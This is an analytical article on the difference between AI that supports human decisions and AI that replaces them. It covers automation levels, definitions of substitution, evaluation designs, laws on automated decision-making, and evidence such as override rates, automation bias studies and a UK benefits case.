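# AI That Supports Human Decisions and AI That Replaces Them: The Distinction and Why Replacement Is Harder to Evaluate

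## What it means for AI to support or to replace a decision

Public agencies, hospitals, banks and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about people, such as whether a claimant receives a benefit, which treatment a patient gets, or who may borrow money. The software ranges from fixed rules to statistical models that have learned from past cases. Supportive AI, also called assistive or augmenting AI, informs or advises a human who keeps the authority to decide. Substitutive AI, also called autonomous or fully automated AI, takes over that authority, so no human judges the individual case.

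It is hard to establish whether either kind of AI does more good than harm, and harder for substitutive AI. When an official still decides, an evaluator can compare the machine's output with a human judgement on each case, but when the AI replaces the official, the evaluator has to find that judgement elsewhere or do without it.

### One claim, four arrangements

Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury stops work and claims a disability benefit, sending the agency her payslips and two hospital letters. The agency could use software only to gather the file. The software would fetch her tax record, request a missing scan and put the pages in order, and an officer would then read the file and decide. The software could also recommend a refusal, which the officer may follow or not. Under a veto arrangement, the software issues the refusal itself unless an officer blocks it within, say,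 five working days. Finally, the software could refuse the claim and send the letter without any officer opening the file.

She might receive the same letter in all four cases. The arrangements differ in how much of the work the software did and, separately, in who had the power to change the outcome of her claim. Engineers have mostly studied the division of work, while philosophers have said more about who holds the power.

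### Stages and levels of automation

The engineering tradition began with the remote control of undersea vehicles, which Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They examined how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation, and their ten-level scale is still a reference point for people who classify AI systems by risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks), traces its grading of autonomy back to that scale.

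A single scale combines things that can vary separately, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished types of automation as well as levels. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the chapter *Automation* of their textbook on human-computer interaction, explain that the types match four stages of human information processing. A person senses something, makes sense of it, decides, and selects a response. A machine can take over gathering information, analysing it, deciding, or acting, each to a different degree.

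In the benefit claim, acquisition means fetching the tax record and the scan. Analysis means working out from them how likely the worker is to qualify. The decision is to award or refuse the benefit, and the action is to pay her or send the letter. An agency could automate acquisition and action almost completely and still leave analysis and the decision to an officer.

The ten levels are easiest to follow for the decision stage. The table paraphrases Hornbæk and colleagues' version, using the claim as the example.

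| Level | What the computer does | In the benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer decides from the file |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every outcome the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows the options | The screen lists the two outcomes that seem to fit |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The software recommends refusal |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | The letter goes out when the officer clicks "approve" |
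| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in time | The letter goes out after five days if no officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The officer receives a notice of the refusal |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request | The officer can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it so determines | The officer sees only the refusals that the software flags |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | No officer hears of the refusal |

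If the software only gathers files, the decision stays at level 1. Recommending a decision is level 4, and acting unless a human vetoes it is level 6. Software that decides alone is at level 7 or above, where no human judges the claim before the refusal takes effect. Small design details can move a system along the scale. Hornbæk and colleagues give the example of a cockpit system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid the ground, which they place at level 4 because the pilot may ignore it. A system that takes control when the pilot fails to act could be anywhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how long the pilot has to respond and what the system reports.

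The boundary between analysis and decision deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the two can look alike on a screen. Hornbæk and colleagues put the difference in the costs and values that any decision assumes. Suppose the software's analysis gives a probability *p* that the worker is entitled to the benefit. Let *R* be the harm of refusing an entitled person and *A* the harm of paying someone who is not entitled. Awarding the benefit has the lower expected harm when

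(1 − *p*) × *A* < *p* × *R*, that is, when *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If a wrongful payment and a wrongful refusal are equally bad, the agency should pay whenever *p*, the probability that the claimant is eligible, is above 0.5. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.25. A claimant with *p* = 0.4 would be refused under the first weighting and paid under the second, even though the probability is the same. An officer who receives only the probability can weigh the harms case by case. When the software decides, someone has already fixed the weighting, perhaps without noticing.

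So humans still have a role in substitutive AI. *Humans and Technology*, a paper on how organisations work with such systems, distinguishes developing a protocol from selecting an action. A manager who sets the threshold at 0.25 has helped develop the protocol, but nobody in the agency has chosen to refuse this particular worker.

Taking over one stage also affects the stages that remain with people. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) apply this to tools meant to help, and argue that many of them unintentionally automate the analysis. The software works through the case separately and presents a result, which the human then has to interpret, as a supervisor would. Asking officers to write down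 their own view first involves them in the work again, but they and the software still analyse the case separately. Holmberg and colleagues contrast this with a "reflection machine", which poses questions about the decision-maker's own reasoning and recommends nothing. The paper is conceptual. It gives a good reason to look at the analysis stage when an agency describes a tool as support, but it does not measure how many tools have this problem.

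The levels describe who does what, but an agency can decide that without deciding who is in charge. In their textbook, Hornbæk and colleagues list three ways to allocate tasks: automate everything possible, give each task to the human or machine that does it better, or minimise cost. Any of these may leave no human with final control, which they call the authority problem.

### Hirmiz's definitions

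The most careful definition available centres on authority. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare* (Hirmiz, 2024), a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, starts from ordinary uses of the word "substitute". A substitute teacher covers some of a colleague's duties for a few days. A substitute decision-maker makes grave choices for an unconscious patient, within legal limits, until the patient recovers. A reserve basketball player has a free hand on the court until the starter returns. Oat milk in a latte is different, because the ordinary milk has no further part in the drink. Hirmiz models the ethically interesting kind of machine substitution on the oat milk, and sets five conditions that a technology must all meet to count as this kind of substitute.

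Condition (a) is that people perceive the technology as having the characteristics that let a human do the job. A robot that replaces workers on a recycling line has to tell materials apart and pick them up, as the workers did. Software that replaces a benefits officer has to read medical letters and apply the rules, but it need not resemble an officer in any other way.

When AI replaces a human decision-maker, the authority to judge and decide passes to the technology. In Hirmiz's example, a customer-service program replaces an employee only if it is allowed to issue refunds and offer discounts as the employee could. If another person must confirm actions the employee could take alone, the program is not a substitute.

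Condition (c) is that the duties of the role pass to the technology, and condition (d) is that responsibility and accountability pass with them. The duties may change in the transfer. For example, a machine that can detect allergies without asking patients about them can still replace the clinician who used to ask. Condition (e) is that the transfer is not temporary.

Two of these conditions are hard to apply in practice. Condition (d) is one of them, because many people doubt that software can bear responsibility at all. If it cannot, nothing meets (d), and no technology counts as substitutive. Hirmiz replies that the practice would be at fault, not the definition, because an organisation would have moved responsibility from someone who can bear it to something that cannot, leaving a "responsibility gap". This reply works if (d) requires only that the officer stop being answerable for the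 claim, but not if it requires the software to become answerable. The weaker reading is the useful one, since it allows an agency to remain answerable as an institution after its officers have stopped deciding.

Under Hirmiz's permanence condition, software that decides an agency's claims alone for six months, before officers take the work back, is not a substitute. Hirmiz says that machines can also replace people temporarily, but that the ethical debate is not about such cases. Researchers can study a refusal from those six months as well as any later one, since no human judged the claim. But an office whose staff expect to get the work back may behave differently from one that has let them go. A short pilot therefore gives stronger evidence about machine decisions than about lasting replacement.

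Assistive technology also has five conditions. It (a) does not need to share the essential characteristics of the person it helps, (b) has less authority to decide than that person, (c) does not take on all of the person's duties, and (d) does not carry the same responsibility for the outcome. Its main function (e) is to do tasks that the person delegates, so that the person can do a larger task faster or better. Hirmiz draws these conditions from human assistants. For example, a doctor's assistant may know the billing software better than the doctor does but cannot override the doctor's orders. Condition (a) excludes nothing, since it only says what an assistant need not have, so the distinction depends on (b), (c) and (d), and in the benefit claim mostly on (b). The program that gathers the file and the program that recommends refusal are both assistive, because the officer can decide against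 them.

In *Against the substitutive approach to AI in healthcare* (2024), Hirmiz goes on to argue that medicine should prefer assistance, mainly on the ground that AI lacks the capacity for empathy and mutual recognition that deep care requires. The definitions do not depend on that conclusion, so someone who favored replacement could use them unchanged.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Hirmiz tests the distinction with the example of an anaesthesiologist whose work is divided among five machines. The first interviews patients before surgery about their medicines and explains the risks. The second turns the answers into a personal plan, the third watches the vital signs and raises alarms, the fourth gives a drug when blood pressure falls, and the fifth prescribes painkillers afterwards. Hirmiz counts each machine as assistive because it takes over one of the doctor's tasks. Together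 they leave the doctor nothing to do, yet a ban on substitutive machines would not cover any of them.

Gradual upgrades can also turn a supporting tool into a replacement. A hospital might buy a program that talks to patients. The next model has wheels, and later ones can find patients, tell drugs apart and dispense them, until the machine does the whole job of a health professional. No single upgrade made it a substitute. This is an example of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

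Software that takes over all of a human teaching assistant's grading and tutorials is a substitute for that person and an assistant to the course. Hirmiz regards this case as a puzzle about words, but it points to a general answer: whether a technology is a substitute depends on its relation to a role. Substitution is "a social and organizational matter" because it depends on whether an organisation has handed the role's duties, authority and responsibility to the technology. The anaesthesiologist's five machines become substitutes only when the hospital decides that they may run without an anaesthesiologist.

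In the benefit claim, for example, an agency that has used recommendations for years could tell its staff that refusals no longer need an officer's signature. The software would be the same, but it would now make the decision to refuse a claim, which an officer used to make. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes a compatible view of agent design. It defines an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It shows how the same agent, with the same model, tools and environment, could work at each of the five levels. Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability, so a simple agent that runs calculations unsupervised in the background has more of it than a very capable agent that must consult its user before every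 step. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with regulated settings, adopts this distinction and adds that the literature has no systematic account of the technical means for raising or lowering a system's autonomy.

The anaesthesia example, however, shows a weakness in Hirmiz's answer. The machine that gives a drug when blood pressure falls assists with the anaesthesiologist's job as a whole, but it has already taken over the narrower role of deciding when to treat a fall in blood pressure. Whether a system assists or replaces someone therefore depends on how the role is defined. Many agencies could let software settle the simple claims and pass the rest to officers. On Hirmiz's wording, which requires a complete transfer, the software would not have replaced the officers, even though no person would have judged the simple claims. For evaluation, it is better to define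 the role as narrowly as the decision itself and to examine each class of claims separately. Hirmiz's relational view permits this, although the examples concern whole professions.

Nominal support here means an arrangement that is supportive on paper but in which the human almost never exercises judgement. Whether to classify it as support or replacement depends on the law and on what records of use show.

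### A system that must give its approval

Hirmiz also describes a hypothetical system that fits neither definition. Clinicians work as they do now, but the law requires an AI's approval before they prescribe a drug or perform a procedure. The AI is not a substitute, because the clinician still makes judgments, but it is not an assistant either, because it can block the clinician's decisions. Hirmiz places it in a category "yet to be identified" and considers such cases rare.

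Suppose an officer at a benefits office examines the worker's claim and wants to pay it, but the payment goes through only if the software also approves it. The officer can still refuse the claim alone but can no longer award it alone. If the software blocks a payment the officer would have made, the software has determined what happens to the worker, even though a human judged her case.

The relational answer fits this case well. The same program, giving the same opinions, would have been assistive the day before the law took effect, so the organisation changed its status, not the machine. The pair of definitions fits less well, because authority can be divided by outcome. The veto arrangement from the start of this section divides it in a similar way with the parties reversed, since there the software refuses and the officer may block. Such arrangements may be less rare than Hirmiz supposes.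 The ten-level scale does not cover the green-light system either. Its levels run from a human who decides everything to a computer that ignores the human, and at none of them does the computer forbid what a human has chosen.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) offers a finer set of questions: who initiates a task, who controls its execution, and who makes the final decision. The clinician in Hirmiz's example initiates the task, controls its execution, and shares the final decision. The paper also describes an "adversarial" role for AI, in which it criticises a human's decision to counter bias. This criticism counts as support as long as the human may overrule it.

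In the green-light system, the officer still forms a view of every claim, so the agency could record what the officer wanted to do in the cases the software blocked. A system can therefore take away part of a person's authority and still leave their judgement available for evaluators to compare with the software's, whereas software that decides alone removes both the authority and the judgement.

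### Whose outcomes count

The scales mostly describe the person operating the system and barely cover the worker with the back injury. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request for an agent's services. If the worker files her claim through an online form that starts the software, she could count as the user, and the five levels would then describe her role but not the officer's. If the agency is the user, the levels don't describe the worker's role at all.

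A decision can involve three parties. The decision-maker is the officer, the software or some combination of them. The affected person is the one the decision is about, here the claimant. Onlookers are not subject to the decision but learn of it, like a neighbour who hears of the refusal and gives up on making her own claim. *The future of artificial intelligence at work* (2021), a review of research on decisions about workers, calls affected people "second parties" and onlookers "third parties". It notes that research first focused on decision-makers, and concludes that people react differently to automated decisions when a human retains some control. That is a reason to expect that results from supportive systems will not simply carry over to substitutive ones.

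A system can affect these parties differently. The recommendation might save the officer twenty minutes a claim without changing any outcome, or it might leave the officer's work unchanged and move hundreds of claimants from award to refusal. A study that measures only the effect on officers would miss the effect on claimants.

### What an evaluation compares

Suppose that the software, deciding alone, refuses the worker, and that six months later she owes two months' rent. Whether the software harmed her depends on what would have happened otherwise. Evaluators call this the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same person under a different decision or a different decision-maker. If *Y*(software) is the rent she owes after the software's decision and *Y*(officer) the rent she would have owed after an officer's, the effect of the replacement on her is

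*Y*(software) − *Y*(officer).

Nobody can observe both outcomes, because she goes through the process only once. Changing the decision is also different from changing who makes it, so a refusal can do serious harm even when replacing the officer does none. If the agency had paid her, she might owe nothing, so the refusal cost her two months' rent. But if an officer would have refused her too, replacing the officer made no difference to her debt.

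Since the missing term can't be observed for any one person, evaluators use a comparator, the group or record of decisions against which they judge a system's results. The choice of comparator usually affects the conclusion. Last year's officers worked under rules and rents that may have since changed. This year's officers may be handling only the claims that were too difficult for the software, which will make them look slow and inconsistent by comparison. A panel of specialists with an hour for each file sets a higher standard than the office ever met. Evaluators can also compare the software with officers who receive its recommendation and then decide. This comparison should matter most to an agency that already has the software, because supportive use is the option it would be giving up. Software might outperform unaided officers and still do worse than officers with its advice, or the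 reverse.

A randomised trial creates its comparison group by chance. Suppose a lottery sends half of the agency's 10,000 new claims to the software and half to officers. The two groups of claimants will be alike on average in their injuries, their savings and the quality of their paperwork, and in things nobody recorded. Any later difference larger than chance would produce is therefore the result of who decided. If 12 per cent of the software's claimants are behind with the rent after six months, compared with 9 per cent of the officers' claimants, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points, plus or minus roughly 1.2 points. Because this is an average, it does not show whether this particular worker would have been better off with an officer.

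The agency also has to choose whether to randomly assign individual claims or whole offices. If it assigns claims within one office, officers with half their usual load may take more care over each file, so the AI would be compared with officers who are less rushed than usual. Assigning whole offices avoids this but gives a much less precise result, because there are only forty offices, compared with 10,000 claims.

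A longitudinal study measures the same people, offices or systems repeatedly over months or years. For the worker, it might record income, rent and health at the refusal, after six months and after two years. A single measurement at six months would miss an appeal she wins in the ninth month or an eviction in the fourteenth. But repeated measurement alone doesn't show what would have happened if officers had decided the claims. If refused claimants' debts grow for two years, the cause may be a general rise in rents. The strongest design is a randomised trial that keeps measuring both groups for years. This is demanding because officers must keep deciding some claims for as long as the agency wants new cases to compare. Once the agency moves every claim to the software, evaluators can still follow the claimants whose cases officers decided earlier, but they can't add new ones to that group.

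## How laws and records of use tell support from replacement

An officer who signs refusals recommended by software may or may not still be making the decision, and legislators have put the boundary between support and replacement in different places. Some laws cover any software that contributes to a decision about a person. Others apply only when no human is involved, so legislators have to define what counts as involvement. A law's scope affects how much people learn about these systems, because the organisations it covers usually have to assess their software or tell people about it.

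| Law | When it covers a system | If a genuine reviewer is added | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The system assists or replaces an official's judgement | The system stays covered | In force for federal departments |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A score substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion | Depends on how much the score counts | In force; the city has enforced it since July 2023 |
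| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A decision with serious effects rests solely on automated processing | Usually outside, unless the reviewer draws strongly on a score | In force; amendment under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Outside | In force since February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Outside | In force; businesses must meet the main duties from January 2027 |

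### Laws that also cover support

Canada has the widest test. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department considers whether a system "assists or replaces human judgment, discretion or critical thought". Partial automation is enough to bring a system under the directive, even if an officer makes the final decision. Software that recommended refusing the warehouse worker's disability claim would therefore be covered. Software that fetched her tax record and matched it to her file would probably be covered too, because the guide's list of covered activities includes presenting an officer with information from several sources. Software that only checked whether she had filled in every mandatory field would not be covered, because that is clerical work.

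The guide also excludes software that applies a straightforward legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. Oddly, it therefore covers a program that writes a summary for an officer but not one that rejects everyone under 18 without human review. The exclusion makes sense if the concern is judgement, because a fixed age limit requires none. But someone whose date of birth was wrong in the database would still lose a benefit, with no officer there to notice the error.

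A Canadian department must assess a system's impact, check its quality, offer people recourse and report publicly, whether or not a human reviewer is involved. The same requirements apply to pilots once their outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. Under the guide, a department must also treat an old system as new if changes to its scope or functions could affect the decision. The guide's examples are better analytical capabilities, a different population of clients and a different service. They don't include removing the officer while leaving the software unchanged, though the list is open-ended.

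New York City's law on hiring software also covers tools that assist decisions, but the city's rules define assistance narrowly. A tool "substantially assists or replaces" discretion only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Employers who use a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as several other criteria doesn't have to have the tool audited.

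Outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that thinks the law doesn't cover it publishes nothing. When California was writing its rules, some commenters told the regulator that businesses had avoided the New York law by keeping a minimal human role. That could explain why so few audits and notices were found, but so could employers using no such tools or ignoring the law.

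### Laws that apply when no human is involved

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that national or EU law authorises. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee click a button. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

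The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had little protection, because the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

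Under the ruling, classification depends on how the lender uses the score. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases. A lender could therefore employ people to sign its refusals and the score might still come under Article 22. To tell whether it does, the scoring company and the lender need to know how often the lender departs from the score. The ruling sets no percentage above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on it.

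Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, the package would allow a fully automated decision that is necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". A bank could then automate its loan refusals without having to show that its staff could not make those decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reads the change as turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The change would also give a bank less reason to keep a human reviewer, whether the review is genuine or a formality.

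None of this is law yet. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position.

Britain has already moved in this direction. Under its 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and whoever applies the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they tell the person and provide a way to contest the result and obtain human intervention. The older, stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including health data. The worker's claim contains two hospital letters, so a British agency that wanted software to refuse it without an officer's involvement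 would face the stricter rules. It would therefore have a strong incentive to describe its officers' involvement as meaningful.

California's drafts show how much can depend on one verb. The CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024), from the state's privacy regulator, covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. Facilitating meant that a human used the output as a key factor, and the draft's example was a reviewer who relies on a score as a primary factor in a significant decision. The final rules drop facilitation. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, the reviewer must

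- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a loan officer meets all three conditions but still treats the score as the main factor, the final rules don't cover that use of the score, though the draft did. Under the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 could still apply to the score.

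In California, a business that adds a human reviewer avoids having to notify consumers before using the technology, let them opt out, give them access to information about the decision, and conduct a risk assessment. Critics warned the regulator, the CPPA, that companies would do the bare minimum, and asked it to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The CPPA declined to add that wording, but replied to the comments in *FSOR Appendix B* that analysing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources" and that a business cannot certify itself out of coverage. It also rejected a request from some businesses for a looser standard, under which a reviewer would only need to be equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate and would not have to review each result.

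California's test is demanding on paper, but it shares a practical weakness with the British and EU tests. A business avoids the duties by having a genuine reviewer, and none of these laws sets an override rate, a minimum review time or any other figure that would show that the reviewer is genuine. The business is the first to judge whether its own reviewers are genuine, and nobody else may ever check unless someone complains or the regulator investigates.

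### Why 98 per cent agreement is ambiguous

These tests are meant to detect nominal support, and the obvious evidence is how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendations. Suppose officers follow the recommendation in 98 per cent of claims. They could be rubber-stamping, or they could be very careful officers using a very good system.

Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that officers overturn, and *f* the share of right ones that they overturn by mistake. The agreement rate is

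*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

An agency that knows only the agreement rate cannot work out how often the software is right, how often officers catch its errors, or how often they overturn correct recommendations. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 claims, and officers in both agree with the software 98 per cent of the time. In the first, the software is right 98 per cent of the time and officers catch every error. In the second, the software is right only 90 per cent of the time, and officers overturn one recommendation in fifty more or less at random, perhaps because their managers expect to see a few overrides.

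| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 200 | 20 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 0 | 180 |
| Agreement with the software | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong decisions sent to claimants | 0 | 1,160 |

The careless officers increase the number of wrong decisions, which would have been 1,000 with the software alone. Even 100 per cent agreement does not prove negligence, since a reviewer who approves everything leaves the same record as a careful reviewer of a flawless system. A high override rate is also ambiguous, because officers might be correcting bad software or overruling good advice.

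An agency learns more from override rates when it breaks them down by officer and over time. If it allocates claims to officers at random and one overturns 6 per cent of recommendations while another overturns 0.1 per cent, the difference comes from the officers, not the files. If a software update makes the recommendations much less accurate and the override rate stays at 2 per cent, the officers are probably not reading the files. The agency still needs an independent way to find out which recommendations were wrong, such as having staff who have not seen the advice re-examine a random sample of claims.

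Review times can show more directly that people are not exercising judgement. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They used software that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. If the figure is right, the doctors were not judging individual cases in any useful sense, because nobody can open and read a patient's file that quickly.

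Longer times are harder to interpret, because an officer who takes eleven minutes may have spent ten of them on the phone. Recording which documents the officer opened helps, as does checking whether hard claims take longer than easy ones. An officer who spends forty seconds on every file, whether it holds one payslip or thirty pages of medical evidence, is probably not reading the evidence.

### Recording judgements before the advice appears

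Even an attentive officer may give up her own view too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence, including one's own correct judgement, contradicts it. It can also lead a person to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. A log that contains only the recommendation and the final decision doesn't show either kind of error.

An agency can look for the first kind by asking officers to record a provisional decision before they see the software's. Suppose an officer does this for 1,000 claims and disagrees with the software on 100 of them. After seeing its advice, she adopts its decision on 84 of the 100, which brings her final agreement rate to 98.4 per cent, almost the same as in the two offices above. But because the agency has her provisional decisions, it can also check whether she was right to change them. It finds that the software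 was right on 60 of the 100 claims, and she switched on 54 of those. Her provisional decision was right on the other 40, and she switched on 30 of those.

She abandoned her own view in 84 of 100 disagreements, which measures the software's influence. Those switches corrected 54 mistakes and introduced 30, so the advice helped overall. She switched in 90 per cent of the cases where the software was right and 75 per cent of those where it was wrong. The 15-point difference suggests that she was using something in the file to tell good advice from bad, though not very well. If the rates were equal, she would be no better than chance at picking out the software's errors.

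Research on doctors uses the same distinctions. Campagner and colleagues report measures of AI's influence from four medical studies with 330 clinicians. In *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues separate harmful influence, automation bias, from beneficial influence, which they call algorithm appreciation. An evaluator who reported only the total would not distinguish doctors who avoided a mistake because of the software from doctors who made one because of it.

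Besides taking officers' time, the method may improve the behaviour it is meant to measure, because writing down a view first makes officers engage with the case again, as Holmberg and colleagues noted. To check for this effect, an agency can ask for first views on only a random tenth of claims and compare the final decisions with those on the rest. If officers override the software much more often in that tenth, they probably rely on it more when nobody asks for their own view.

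### Planting wrong recommendations

The most direct way to estimate *c*, the share of errors that reviewers catch, is to insert errors on purpose. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener reacts. A benefits agency could plant 100 wrong recommendations among several thousand genuine ones. If officers caught 85, the estimate of *c* would be 85 per cent, plus or minus about 7 points. An officer who approves everything would catch none, even if the software is usually right.

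In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent, so experience reduced the problem, but much of it remained. The radiologists rated no images without suggestions, so harder images could explain some of the gap in accuracy, but probably not all of it, given its size.

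These were qualified people with full authority to disagree, so they seem to meet at least the first and third of California's conditions. It is less clear whether they "analysed" the output, as the second requires. A regulator could decide that a reviewer who misses most planted errors has not analysed anything, or that making the effort counts as analysis even when it is done badly, but the result is the same for the person refused a loan or a benefit.

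The agency has to intercept each planted error before it reaches a claimant, and the errors should resemble the software's real mistakes. Officers will notice a recommendation to refuse someone because of an impossible age, but they might still miss one based on a misread hospital letter. Staff may also become more alert if they know that tests are under way, which helps protect claimants but makes the results a less reliable measure of how well staff normally catch errors.

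### Staff who pass on the software's decisions

In some jobs, a person still deals with the customer after software has taken over the decision. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used, five of them in finance. The bankers and loan officers worked with automated underwriting systems that approved or denied loans, and then had to tell customers the result. One said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it".

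The staff often had little information to explain the system's decisions. One loan officer recalled two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan, and could only apologize. Others described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical emergency or a natural disaster and who, based on the staff's experience, seemed to have been misjudged by the system. The staff had few ways to add that context or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, because the workers answer for outcomes they do not control.

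This is substitutive AI, even though the customer deals with a person throughout and could truthfully be told that a human was involved. The loan officer has no power to change the decision, so the arrangement fails California's third condition more clearly than an office where staff could overrule the software but never do.

The interviews also suggest why override rates may be low even when staff have formal authority. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that the AI's recommendation becomes the starting point, and that anyone who disagrees has to justify it to the team. If accepting the recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a meeting, staff may agree 98 per cent of the time to avoid the meeting. An evaluator should therefore find out what an override requires before drawing conclusions from how rarely it happens.

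One restaurant worker reported the opposite problem, in which staff followed the scheduling system for a while after an inspector's visit and then went back to doing what they wanted. The software had less authority in practice than it had officially, and a study done at the time of the visit would have missed this. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these patterns are, and Lee and colleagues had the workers' accounts but not the decision records. The interviews do show that job titles and customer contact are poor evidence of who decides.

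### A live case: choosing which benefit claims to review

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims its staff should review. Universal Credit is the main working-age benefit, and the reviews are part of Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff check existing claims that may be incorrect. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department says staff will make all the decisions.

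Two decisions need to be classified separately. The later one is whether a claim is correct and what the claimant should receive. If, as the department says, staff examine the evidence and decide, the model has not replaced them in this decision. It may not even support them, unless they can see the score or know why the claim came to them.

The earlier decision is whom to review. The model supports that decision if an official chooses among its suggestions, but it replaces human judgement at that stage if its top-ranked claims go straight into a reviewer's queue, because no human has judged whether each person should face a review. The department's assurance about staff decisions does not settle which arrangement it is testing. The difference would hardly matter under Canada's guide, because the guide covers both sorting clients' applications by machine-defined criteria and using biometric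 technology to target people for extra scrutiny. Under the British test, someone would first have to decide whether selection has a significant effect on the claimant.

The older systems at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) suggest that a score can affect a claimant before any human decides. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes software that scores requests for an advance, a payment that covers a new claimant's costs until the first regular one arrives. DWP's published fairness assessment of the model lists the timing of payments to the people it refers as one of its effects on claimants. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) showed payment on hold while a human reviewed each high-scoring claim. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that a senior official told MPs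 the department had since stopped routinely suspending flagged claims. During a pause, someone whose claim was entirely correct could lose weeks of income because of a score, before any human had reached a conclusion about her.

Even without a pause, a review takes up the claimant's time and may cause worry. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that staff found 20 per cent of reviewed claims incorrect in 2024–25, a lower share than the department had expected. About 8,000 of every 10,000 reviews therefore involved people whose claims were correct. A model that raised the share of incorrect claims among those reviewed to 30 per cent would find more errors and spare 1,000 of those people a review, which is a good argument for using one. But it could also concentrate the remaining 7,000 unnecessary reviews on groups such as claimants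 with irregular earnings or unusual households. Checking the accuracy of the final decisions would not reveal this, because those claims would all still be decided correctly.

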